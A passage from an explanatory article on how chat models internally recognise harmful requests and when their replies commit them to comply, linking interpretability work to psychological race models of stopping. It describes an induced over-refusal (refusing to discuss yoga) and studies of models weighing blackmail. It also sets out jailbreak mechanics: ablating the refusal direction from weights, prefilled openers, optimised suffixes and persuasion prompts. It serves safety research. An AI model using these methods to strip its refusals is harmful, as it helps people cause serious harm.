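# When language models recognise harmful requests and when their output commits them to comply

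## What happens inside a language model between a harmful request and its reply?

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers train to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse requests whose answers could help someone do serious harm. A refusal is usually short and opens with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Most chat models refuse most plainly worded harmful requests, but they fail often enough that many researchers study the failures, which they call jailbreaks.

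In some of these failures, researchers find a signal in the model's internal numbers that marks the request as harmful, yet the model answers anyway. One possible explanation is that the signal appears too late, or that it appears early but loses its influence once the model has written the opening words of a helpful answer. To test whether timing is the cause, researchers have to measure when the signal appears, how much of the answer must exist before compliance is nearly certain, and when the answer becomes useful to someone who means harm. Psychologists have long studied a similar problem, how people cancel a movement they have already begun, and their models may or may not apply to language models.

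"Recognise" and "commit" are shorthand here. A model recognises harm if some stated method can detect harmfulness from its internal state, which does not establish whether the model is aware of it. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models of roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters, which anyone can download and whose internals outsiders can therefore study. Findings from these small models may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

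### From the request to the first word of the answer

Suppose someone types "How do I break into my neighbour's email account?" A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. This request comes to about a dozen tokens.

According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers, a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, so software has to flatten the whole conversation into one sequence. Control tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. After the user's turn, the software usually appends the assistant header, the special tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. If a model needs this header and the software leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

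Whoever controls the sequence can also write the first words of the answer. Hugging Face's software has an option for this, and developers use it for innocent purposes such as steering an answer into a particular data format. Opening tokens that someone else supplies and the model then continues are a prefill. (Engineers also use that word for the model's pass over the prompt before it writes anything. "Prompt processing" is the clearer name for that pass.)

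During prompt processing each token becomes a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and the vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3 8B. Each layer adds something to the vector. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step through layer $l$ at position $i$ as

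$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

Attention (Attn) brings in information from other positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information already at each position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, describes the residual stream as a shared channel that all these components read from and write to.

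The subscript $1{:}i$ means that each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. The state at "break" therefore contains nothing about "email account". *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only the last prompt position, at the end of the assistant header, has access to the entire input. The model predicts the next token from that position.

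To make that prediction the model converts the final vector at the last position into one score $z_k$ for every token $k$ in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

After a harmful request, much of the probability for the first token of the reply tends to fall on a few tokens that open refusals. Arditi and colleagues observed that refusals by Gemma 2B generally begin with "I", and they used the summed probability of such openers to estimate whether a model would refuse, without generating any text. This estimate covers only the opening, and a reply that opens with a refusal can still comply. They print one such answer from a modified Qwen 72B, which begins by refusing and then outlines the harmful procedure.

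A sampler now picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, and other settings draw at random, often after discarding the unlikely tail. The software appends the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again to get the next. This is autoregressive generation, in which the model produces text one token at a time, each conditioned on the prompt and on all earlier tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the probability of a whole sequence as a product of these steps. For an answer with tokens $a_1$ to $a_m$ after a prompt $q$, the product is

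$$P(a_1 a_2 \cdots a_m \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q)\; P(a_2 \mid q, a_1)\; \cdots\; P(a_m \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{m-1}).$$

Under this arrangement, the answer cannot change the states at the prompt's positions, so any mark of harmfulness there stays available throughout the answer. Later positions do not necessarily use it.

The other consequence is that a high layer can affect the bottom layers only through the sampled token. In the equations above, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones, never from a higher layer to a lower one. What layer 25 computes while the model produces one token can directly affect layer 26 and above at later positions, but not the bottom layers. If the sampled token is "Sure", it enters the next pass at the bottom layer, in the same way as a "Sure" that somebody else typed.

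### Depth, position and clock time

A claim that harmfulness "becomes readable early" could refer to an early layer, an early word of the request or an early word of the answer. Depth is measured in layers within a single pass, and every token goes through all of them. Position in the prompt is measured in tokens of the request and its formatting. The wording limits how early in the prompt harmfulness can be read, because a request that begins "How do I break into my" could still end in "own car". Position in the answer is measured in tokens that the model has already produced or that someone has supplied.

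None of these is clock time. The hardware processes all the prompt tokens in parallel and then generates answer tokens one by one, as Oakland University's teaching page *KV-Cache* illustrates. Prompt tokens 3 and 12 can pass through layer 10 at the same moment, so the nine-position gap between them need not take any time. Nine positions in the answer ordinarily take nine passes through the model, and the time in milliseconds depends on the hardware. Any comparison with human reaction times has to account for this, since people's stopping times are measured in milliseconds and the model results are in tokens or layers.

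### Recognition, commitment and delivery

The recognition point is the earliest token position at which a stated method can detect harmfulness in the model's internal state. The definition includes the method because a better classifier or a different layer may give an earlier point. The commitment point is the earliest token position after which newly sampled continuations almost always end in the same outcome, either refusal or compliance. Studies differ in how they estimate this point and in what they count as "almost always". The delivery point is the position at which the output first contains usable harmful content.

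In an invented example, a probe detects harmfulness at the last prompt token. For the first seven tokens of the answer, fresh continuations still split between refusing and complying. From answer token 8 nearly all of them comply. The answer then spends some fifty tokens on a friendly introduction and a disclaimer, and the first usable instruction appears at token 60. The signal came before commitment and did not prevent it, and a check that ran during generation would still have had 52 tokens in which to act. Other orders are possible:

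| Invented case | Recognition | Commitment | Delivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early signal, harmful answer | last prompt token | answer token 8, to compliance | answer token 60 |
| Late signal, harmful answer | answer token 30 | answer token 8, to compliance | answer token 60 |
| Ordinary refusal | last prompt token | last prompt token, to refusal | never |
| Very short harmful answer | answer token 15 | last prompt token, to compliance | answer token 3 |

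The remedy depends on when the signal that a request is harmful appears and how long the answer is. If the signal appears early, training might give it more influence over the first few tokens. If it appears late, the model would have to break off an answer it has already begun, or something outside the model would have to stop it. A very short answer leaves almost no time even for a check that reads every token as it appears, so it is probably safer to hold the text back until the check has finished.

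The order also depends partly on how answers are graded. If a grader counts any answer with usable harmful content as compliance, the model commits no later than when it delivers that content, because nothing it writes afterwards can change the grade. A grader that searches for refusal phrases anywhere in the text would record a refusal even if the answer gave the harmful content and then apologised. Arditi and colleagues used this kind of phrase search. They knew its weaknesses and added a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe.

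*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for arithmetic. It cuts off a model's written reasoning at intervals and tests whether the model can already give the right answer. It also tests whether the answer stays right at every later cut. A model can reach the right answer and still change it later, much as a harm signal can be present before it is settled whether the model will comply.

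### What probes, interventions and resampling can show

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. Researchers collect residual-stream vectors $h$ at one layer and position, label each by whether the request was harmful, and fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score $w^\top h + b$ separates the two groups. High accuracy on new requests shows that the activations contain information about harmfulness, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) raised this problem, and Barez and colleagues list "the model uses this" among the claims that a probe cannot support.

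The information a probe can read from a model's activations can differ greatly from the information that drives its output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the activations into thousands of separate features and ranked these twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, against 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. The study tested truthfulness and did not directly measure refusal, but the same thing could easily happen there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse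 in image models that count objects, where swapping some activations changed the prediction even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

Probes can also learn features other than harmfulness. The probes in *False Sense of Security* (2025) detected harmful inputs with over 98% accuracy on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on data from other sources. Researchers who use such a probe to locate where a model recognises a harmful request may only find where certain suspicious words became readable. If a probe is used only to flag harmful requests, it matters less whether the model itself uses the information the probe detects, but the probe still has to work on requests unlike those it was trained on.

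Researchers test whether a signal inside the model affects its output by changing that signal. Steering adds a vector to the activations, while ablation removes their component along some direction. If refusals appear or disappear, the direction has a causal influence. A null result is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Barez and colleagues note, the model may hold the same information in more than one place. A positive result also has limits, since the added vector may disturb several features at once.

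Resampling uses only the model's text. Researchers take the text up to some token, generate many continuations from there, and count the outcomes. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this token by token with GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. On one trivia question, the correct answer remained the most likely outcome until token 34, where the distribution suddenly concentrated on a wrong one. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) applied the method to refusal in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, with 10 continuations from each cut. Ten are enough to see large shifts but not to establish that a model almost always refuses from a given point, because ten refusals out of ten are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true compliance rate of up to 26%. With a hundred refusals out of a hundred, that limit falls to about 3%.

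Resampling also distinguishes a predictable outcome from a fixed one. Suppose a model refuses a certain request in 90% of runs. A probe that predicts refusal at the last prompt token will be right 90% of the time, but the outcome isn't fixed at that point, because the model doesn't refuse in the other 10% of runs. Under greedy decoding, the same prompt should give the same answer every time, so the outcome is fixed before the first word, though in a fairly trivial sense. A commitment point is therefore meaningful only when the sampling settings are specified.

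The source of the text before the cut also matters. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into the written reasoning of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects. A prefill comes from outside the model, so the number of tokens that commits a model to complying may differ between a prefill and an answer the model began itself.

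### The refusal direction

Much of the later work starts from an experiment by Arditi and colleagues on models that their developers have long since replaced. They studied 13 open-weight chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. In each model they looked for a refusal direction, a direction in activation space that induces refusal when added and suppresses it when removed.

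The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At every layer and every formatting token after the instruction, they subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one to get a candidate vector. They then used a smaller validation set to choose the vector whose removal suppressed refusal most, considering only vectors that induced refusal when added and barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts when removed. They excluded the top fifth of the layers, where a vector might just encode the word "I". In 9 of the 13 models, the chosen vector came from the last prompt token. In both Llama-3 models, it came from the marker that closes the user's turn, four tokens earlier.

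Ablation replaces every activation $x$ with $x - \hat r\hat r^\top x$, where $\hat r$ is the chosen direction at unit length. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but after ablation they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. Adding the vector had the opposite effect, and Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The team also built the ablation permanently into the weights and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a grader judges the model to have answered harmfully. The grader here was the classifier from the HarmBench test set. For Qwen 7B, the rate rose from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama-2 7B, it rose from zero to 22.6% with the model's default safety instructions in the prompt, and reached 79.9% without them.

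This is strong evidence that the direction matters in these models, but much weaker evidence about when it matters. The team removed or added the direction at every token position in both the prompt and the answer, so the results do not show whether refusal is determined at the last prompt token or depends on the signal persisting while the model writes.

Later work found that more than one direction can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found, in all the models it tested, regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. Many of these differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical), but steering along any of them had much the same effect on behaviour. In the four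 reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, ablation was less reliable and typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5–30%.

Arditi and colleagues were also unsure what their direction represents, and said it might be "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They found that adding a string of optimised nonsense to the end of a harmful request reduced the direction's activity in Qwen 1.8B to about the level of harmless requests. Earlier, Andy Zou and colleagues had found a representation of harmfulness that such strings hardly altered. If both results hold, a model can lose the signal to refuse while keeping the signal that the request is harmful. Later researchers looked for a separate harmfulness direction, one that marks harmful requests whether or not the model refuses them.

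## What is a race model of stopping, and how could it apply to refusal?

A pedestrian about to step into the road sees a car coming and has to cancel the step. Whether this works depends on how soon the step would have happened and how long it takes to cancel. Psychologists can time a movement directly, but they can't time a successful stop this way because it produces no movement. Race models let them calculate how long stopping takes from the occasions when people fail to stop.

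Similar arithmetic may help explain why a chat model that carries a signal of harm still answers. The signal may come too late to stop the answer if it appears only a few tokens before the harmful content, but a slow stopping process is a poor explanation if the signal appears long before then.

### The stop-signal task

*The Stop-Signal Paradigm* (Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan, 2018) describes the standard laboratory stopping task in detail. A participant sees an arrow and presses the left or right key to match it. On a minority of trials, a stop signal, often a tone, follows the arrow after a short delay, and the participant must try not to press. People usually manage to hold back if the tone comes soon after the arrow, and usually fail if it comes just before they would have pressed.

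The idea of a race grew out of experiments like this one. In 1973 Ollman proposed that people set themselves a deadline and can stop only if they detect the signal before the deadline, but the data did not support Ollman's specific assumptions. In 1984 Gordon Logan and William Cowan published the version that now dominates the field. In their theory a stop signal, or an error during performance, starts a stop process that races against whatever thought or action is under way.

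The arrow starts the go process and the tone starts the stop process. If the go process finishes first, the participant presses the key. Let $T$ be the go time, $d$ the delay between arrow and tone, and $s$ the stop-signal reaction time, which is the estimated time a person needs to cancel an action after a signal to stop. The stop process starts $d$ milliseconds after the arrow and finishes at $d+s$, so stopping succeeds when

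$$d + s < T.$$

Go times vary from trial to trial. If the stop time is constant, the probability that the participant presses the key despite the tone is

$$P(\text{respond} \mid d) = F_{\text{go}}(d+s),$$

where $F_{\text{go}}(t)$ is the share of go times no longer than $t$.

Suppose someone fails to stop on 40% of trials when the delay is 250 ms. According to the model, the go process was among its fastest 40% on those trials. The researcher sorts the response times from trials without a tone and finds the time that separates the fastest 40% from the rest. With 1,000 such trials, this is the 400th fastest time. If it is 460 ms, the stop process must have finished 460 ms after the arrow. It began with the tone at 250 ms, so the stop-signal reaction time is $460 - 250 = 210$ ms.

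Soltanifar, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Mixture Modelling of Stop Signal Reaction Time Distributions*, give the general form of this estimate:

$$s = Q_{\text{go}}\big(1 - P(\text{stop} \mid d)\big) - d.$$

The quantile function $Q_{\text{go}}$ gives the go time at a given percentile. In the example, $P(\text{stop} \mid d)$ is 0.6, so the formula uses the 40th percentile.

Testing the model requires a second delay, because one delay only gives an estimate of the stop time. If the same person hears the tone at 350 ms, the stop process should finish at 560 ms. If 70% of the go times are shorter than that, the person should fail to stop on about 70% of these trials. A very different failure rate would be evidence against the assumption that the stop time is constant.

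### How failures change with the delay

The inhibition function plots failure rate against delay. It rises from zero, when the tone comes early enough that people always stop, to one, when it comes too late for anyone to stop. Slower responding shifts the curve right, because the stop process has longer to finish. Slower stopping shifts it left, and more variable go times make it flatter.

Matzke and colleagues point out that two people with the same ability to stop can have different failure rates if one of them responds faster. Failure rates alone are therefore a poor measure of the ability to stop. People can also change their failure rate by responding more slowly. In a 1966 experiment by Lappin and Eriksen, participants slowed down enough to keep their failure rate constant across delays.

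The full version of Logan and Cowan's model lets the stop time vary as well:

$$P(\text{respond} \mid d) = \int_0^\infty f_{\text{go}}(t)\,\big[1 - F_{\text{stop}}(t-d)\big]\,dt.$$

For each go time $t$, the bracket gives the probability that the stop process is still unfinished, and the integral averages this probability over all go times. Equivalently, stopping succeeds when $d < T_{\text{go}} - T_{\text{stop}}$, so the inhibition function is the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two times. The mean of this difference is the mean go time minus the mean stop time, and if the two times are independent, its variance is the sum of their variances.

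Many laboratories use the result for the mean. They lengthen the delay by 50 ms after each successful stop and shorten it by 50 ms after each failed one until the participant fails about half the time. They then subtract the average delay from the average go time to estimate the average stop time. This method overestimates the stop time if go times have a long slow tail or if the participant gradually slows down.

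The model also predicts that when people press the key despite the tone, they will respond faster on average than on trials without a tone. Many experiments have found this. The go process must have finished before the stop process on these trials, which excludes many of the slow responses. As the delay grows, the stop process prevents fewer of the slow responses, so the two averages should converge.

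### Independence and trigger failure

These calculations take go times from trials without a tone and apply them to trials with one. That requires context independence, meaning that the distribution of go times is the same whether or not a stop signal occurs. If people respond more cautiously once they hear the tone, the estimate will be wrong. The model also assumes stochastic independence, meaning that the speed of the go process on a given trial does not predict the speed of the stop process. Simple stopping tasks mostly satisfy both assumptions, but tasks in which people must stop for some signals and ignore others often do not.

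Both assumptions allow the same factor to affect both processes. For example, a drug or a harder task might slow both on average, and the equations would still hold.

A participant may also fail because the stop process never starts. Soltanifar and colleagues define a trigger failure as a case in which the participant fails to diagnose and interpret the stop signal correctly and so makes no attempt to stop. If this happens on a share $q$ of stop trials and the stop time is constant on the rest, then

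$$P(\text{respond} \mid d) = q + (1-q)\,F_{\text{go}}(d+s).$$

Even at the shortest delay, the failure rate cannot fall below $q$. Ignoring trigger failures also makes people look slower at stopping than they are. Suppose $q$ is 10% in the earlier example. Then 10 of every 100 stop trials are trigger failures and 30 of the other 90 are lost races, so the relevant go time is at the 33rd percentile instead of the 40th. If that time is 445 ms, the estimated stop-signal reaction time falls from 210 to 195 ms.

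A slow stop process and an unreliable trigger need different remedies. An earlier stop signal helps when the stop process would otherwise narrowly lose the race, but not when the signal fails to start that process at all. Researchers have found trigger failures in healthy people, so the distinction matters beyond clinical cases.

### The point of no return

Some psychologists think the last part of the go process is ballistic, meaning it must run to completion once it has begun. Matzke and colleagues leave this stage out of their main equations. They admit that the omission is probably unrealistic, but say experiments have found that the ballistic stage is very brief and occurs very late.

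*Probing for Intentions*, an article on measuring when people intend to act, reports that Matsuhashi and Hallett put the point of no return about 130 ms before the movement, whereas Schultze-Kraft and colleagues put it 200 ms before. The Schultze-Kraft experiment used brain recordings to detect in real time that someone was preparing to move. People could still cancel the movement after the start of the readiness potential, a build-up of brain activity before a voluntary movement. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, which describes the experiment, adds that the point of no return probably varies from trial to trial and may be impossible to locate on any single trial.

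In a race model, a movement can appear to have a point of no return even if no stage of it is ballistic, meaning impossible to stop once begun. Someone who needs 200 ms to stop cannot cancel a movement due in 150 ms, because the stop process will finish too late. The interval between the last effective stop signal and the movement therefore includes the time needed to stop, so it does not measure a ballistic stage alone.

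Measurements taken closer to the muscles better distinguish starting an action from being unable to stop it. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* (2024) reports that on some trials the force on a sensor began to change and the person still stopped, while a change beyond a certain threshold led to movement. Similarly, a chat model that opens its answer with "Sure" may still be able to refuse.

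### Stopping in the middle of a word

A language model's answer is a long sequence rather than a single action like a key press. The closest human parallel is typing, which Logan studied in 1982. In four experiments, experienced typists typed single words or sentences and had to stop when they heard a tone or saw the display change. Logan wanted to know whether typists control their typing a whole word at a time or in smaller pieces.

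Typists usually managed to hold back the last letter of a word, and their success depended strongly on the word's length. If they had to finish every word they began, they would almost never have held back the last letter, however long the word was. They would also have typed fewer letters after the signal when it came later, and more when the word was longer. Neither pattern appeared, apart from one exception in the experiment with sentences. Logan concluded that the unit of control was smaller than the word.

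Teichert and Ferrera (2015), in *A new paradigm and computational framework to estimate stop-signal reaction time distributions*, report that Logan's typists left about 200 ms between key presses on average. The typists were equally likely to stop at any point in a word or sentence, and their stopping time did not depend on whether the signal came before or after they began typing. Soltanifar and colleagues put the stopping time for continuous actions such as typing at close to 200 ms in young adults. These figures imply that the typists made about one more key press after the signal, on average.

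The number of extra presses depends on typing speed as well as stopping speed. Teichert and Ferrera asked six people to press keys in any order as fast as they could, and their presses came about 30 ms apart. At that rate, someone with a stopping time of 200 ms would make six or seven more presses. Teichert and Ferrera treated the task as a sequence of go processes, one for each key press, ended by a single stop process. A language model's answer has much the same outward form, with tokens in place of key presses.

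### Mapping the race onto a chat model

The mapping that follows is an analogy. It applies a model of human action to measurements that AI researchers made for other purposes.

The go process corresponds to continuing a compliant answer and the stop process to refusing. The delay corresponds to the number of answer tokens before the recognition point. If harm is already readable from the prompt, the delay is zero.

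The choice of finish line is less obvious. In the arrow task it is the key press. For a chat model the natural choice is the delivery point, because a refusal after that cannot take back the harmful content.

| In the race | In a chat model | How researchers could measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go process | Continuing a compliant answer | Sample answers with refusal suppressed |
| Go time | Answer tokens up to the delivery point | Grade the answer token by token |
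| Stop signal | Harmfulness becomes readable in the internal state | Apply a probe at each position |
| Signal delay | Answer tokens before the recognition point | Count them |
| Stop-signal reaction time | Further tokens before refusal takes hold | Infer it from harmful-answer rates, or find the break in the text |
| Trigger failure | A readable signal starts no refusal | Combine probes with steering or ablation |
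| Point of no return | Commitment point, for compliance | Resample from successive cuts |

Let $r$ be the number of answer tokens before recognition and $s$ the further tokens before refusal takes hold. If $F_D(n)$ is the share of uninterrupted answers that deliver harmful content by token $n$, the race gives

$$P(\text{harmful content} \mid r) = F_D(r+s).$$

In an invented example, refusal takes effect five tokens after the model recognises harm. If the model recognises harm ten tokens into its answer, refusal takes effect at token 15. If 30% of uninterrupted answers would give the harmful content by then, the rate of harmful answers is 30%. If the model can recognise harm from the prompt, before it starts answering, only answers that give the harmful content within five tokens get through, and these might be 4% of the total.

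A model might deliver harmful content at token 60 even though a probe could read harm from the prompt. If stopping takes five tokens, refusal should have taken hold 55 tokens before delivery, so slow stopping is an implausible explanation. In a race model, this is a trigger failure, because the signal was present but did not start a refusal.

The curve $F_D$ is hard to measure because a harmful request itself contains the stop signal, while psychologists get their go times from trials without one. Suppressing the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, would produce uninterrupted answers to the same requests. But it might also change how quickly those answers reach the harmful content, which would violate context independence.

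Stopping may be easier to observe in a chat model than in the arrow task, because the text shows where the model breaks off an answer. Psychologists have a comparable measure in tasks where people track a moving target. They can see the hand slow down after the signal, so they can measure the stop time directly, without assuming that going and stopping are independent.

### Where the mapping strains

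A typist's stop process continues between key presses, whereas a language model's only computation between tokens is the pass that produces the next one. Faster hardware would speed up complying and refusing equally and leave the outcome unchanged. A model's stop time can therefore be stated only in tokens, with no equivalent to a human typist's stop time of 200 ms.

People who expect a stop signal can wait before they respond, as Lappin and Eriksen's participants did. A chat model passes each token through the same stack of layers, however difficult the decision, so it can delay only by writing more tokens before it delivers anything harmful, such as a long introduction or, in a reasoning model, several paragraphs of reasoning.

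A more serious problem is that a chat model processes the entire request before it writes a word, whereas a participant in the arrow task is already preparing a response when the tone arrives. If the request is plainly harmful, the go and stop signals arrive together. This looks more like a go/no-go task, in which each stimulus shows from the outset whether to respond. A true stop-signal delay occurs only when the harm first becomes detectable during the answer.

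Each compliant token becomes part of the context for the next, so it may make further compliance more likely and refusal less likely. That would violate stochastic independence, because progress in the go process would slow the stop process. Later versions of the race model let the two processes interact, or let the stop process cut off the input to the go process.

The source of variation also differs between people and language models. Human go times vary between trials even when the stimulus is the same. Under greedy decoding, a language model's failure rate on any one prompt is either zero or one, so any curve has to come from random sampling or from many different requests. A 40% rate could mean that the model answers every request harmfully in 40% of runs, or that it always answers 40% of the requests harmfully and never the rest. A race model could describe either pattern, but the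 causes would differ.

In *A computational model of inhibitory control in frontal cortex and basal ganglia*, Wiecki and Frank (2018) distinguish the stop-signal task, which asks people only to withhold a response, from tasks in which they must replace one response with another. Because a refusal is itself a reply, it seems closer to the stop-change task, a variant in which people cancel one response and then make a different one. Matzke and colleagues report that people appear to stop first and then make the replacement response. In one experiment, delaying the instruction about which replacement to make had little effect on whether they stopped. It is an open question whether a language model's breaking off compliance can be separated from its writing a refusal, since the first word of the refusal may do both.

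In the race model, whichever process finishes first settles the trial, but a chat model can start to refuse and then comply, as the modified Qwen 72B did in the example from Arditi and colleagues.

Logan and Irwin (2000) note that the race model applies equally well to key presses, hand squeezes, typing, arm movements and eye movements, and that it gives little insight into the underlying processes. The race model could likewise fit refusal in a language model well without identifying the layers or features responsible.

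### What the race predicts about refusal

Taken literally, with the delivery point as the finish line, the race makes these predictions:

- The later harm becomes readable, the more often the model should deliver harmful content. A stop time estimated at one recognition point should predict the rates at the others.
- Answers that take longer to reach the harmful content should fail less often. An introduction of 20 extra tokens should move the whole inhibition function 20 tokens to the right.
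- Harmful answers that get through should be quick ones. They should deliver sooner, on average, than answers to the same requests with refusal suppressed.
- If refusal can start only once the model is writing its own tokens, a prefill of $k$ tokens should have the same effect as a delay of $k$ tokens in recognition. Its wording should matter only insofar as it brings the harmful content closer.
- If models stop as typists do, refusal should take about as many tokens when harm becomes readable at answer token 5 as when it does so at token 50. Having already written a long compliant passage should not, in itself, make stopping harder.
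- When harm has not yet become readable, the commitment point should precede delivery by roughly the stop time. If refusal takes five tokens but the model commits 50 tokens before delivery, the finish line must lie somewhere earlier, perhaps in the opening phrase.
- Trigger failures should leave some harmful answers even when recognition is early and delivery is late. Training that speeds up refusal should move the curve to the right, while training that makes the signal start a refusal more reliably should lower the rate that remains at the shortest delays.

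## When does a model first register that a request is harmful?

In the race model, a stop signal that arrives early should leave plenty of time to refuse. Arditi and colleagues looked for their refusal direction only at the formatting tokens after the user's request. Several teams have since looked at the request itself, and most report that they can detect harmfulness in the model's internal state before it writes its first word. However, the best-known of these results may depend largely on whether the request ends in a word or a punctuation mark.

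### Two positions at the end of the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, started from an observation about formatting. When they left out the tokens that a chat template adds after the user's instruction, models refused significantly fewer harmful requests. The last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt both have access to the entire instruction, so the team asked what changes between them. (Leaving out the template also puts the model in a format it rarely met in training, so the drop in refusals proves little by itself.)

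Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, which makes it hard to tell a signal of harm from a signal of refusal. The team therefore collected the exceptions too: harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. All were plain instructions without jailbreak techniques. The requests that the model handled correctly defined two reference clusters, with averages $\mu_{\text{RH}}$ (refused, harmful) and $\mu_{\text{AH}}$ (accepted, harmless). One of the team's measures of where an exception with activation $h$ belongs is

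$$\Delta(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{RH}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{AH}}),$$

which is larger when the exception looks more like a refused harmful request. The exceptions changed sides between the two positions:

| Request | Model's response | Nearer cluster at the instruction's last token | Nearer cluster at the prompt's last token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | Refuses | Refused harmful (by definition) | Refused harmful (by definition) |
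| Harmless | Answers | Accepted harmless (by definition) | Accepted harmless (by definition) |
| Harmful | Answers | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless | Refuses | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations therefore group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, and a few formatting tokens later they group by what the model is going to do. The team repeated the measurement at neighbouring tokens, and both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in every model only at the instruction's last token.

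Zhao and colleagues objected to their own interpretation that the activations at the end of the prompt might still represent harmfulness, with the model misjudging the exceptions. If the model mistook a harmful request for a harmless one, the request would cluster with the harmless ones and the model would answer it. Clustering can't settle this, so they turned to interventions.

### Separating judgement from refusal

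The team computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, at the instruction's last token. They took a refusal direction from the last token of the prompt. In Llama-2 the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular. Adding either direction made Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 models refuse harmless requests. This complicates the claim that the two represent different things, because a direction that makes a request look harmful and one that only produces words of refusal would both have this effect.

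The reply-inversion test distinguishes a signal of harm from a signal that promotes refusal words. The researchers described what a user wanted, asked whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A signal of harm should push the model towards "Certainly", a word that normally opens a helpful answer, while a signal that promotes refusal words should push it towards "No".

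When Zhao and colleagues asked the model about a user who wants to make a cake, it answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it. When asked about a user who wants to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and either reversing the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

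The switch to "Certainly" is the strongest result in the paper, since a direction that only produced refusals would not cause it. In the bomb example, the refusal direction led the model to deny that a bomb could cause harm, which a push towards words like "No" would explain but a signal of danger should not cause. The cake example is weaker evidence about the refusal direction than it seems, because if the direction promotes "No" directly, it could also raise the model's assessment of harm without visibly changing the answer.

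Zhao and colleagues confirmed to a reader that "refusal" in this test means answering "No". They described the refusal direction as shallow because it elicits whatever refusal-like words suit the context. They said that if the prompt did not require one of two words, the steered model might sometimes ignore the question and decline to answer.

The test is also weak evidence about timing, because the question about harm comes after the instruction and the model has further tokens in which to work out its answer. The switch shows that these models have a representation of harm that is separable from refusal and affects their output, but not that this representation is complete by the instruction's last token.

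### Jailbreaks and Latent Guard

If models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, an attack could suppress one and leave the other. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts in general moved activations at the end of the prompt away from the refusal cluster. For some kinds of jailbreak, however, activations at the end of the instruction still lay well inside the harmful cluster. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful instructions also left the harmfulness measured from their activations largely unchanged.

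They used this to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to classify unsafe content. On persuasion prompts, which argue for the harmful request, Latent Guard reached 75% accuracy with Qwen2's activations, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. This was Latent Guard's best result. On the other techniques, they describe it as competitive with Llama Guard 3 and sometimes better.

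The persuasion set contained only harmful prompts that the model had failed to refuse, so accuracy here is the share that each guard flagged, and a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The team also tested harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused and reports that Latent Guard did particularly well on them, so indiscriminate flagging is unlikely to explain its score on the persuasion set.

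### What the instruction's last token might really encode

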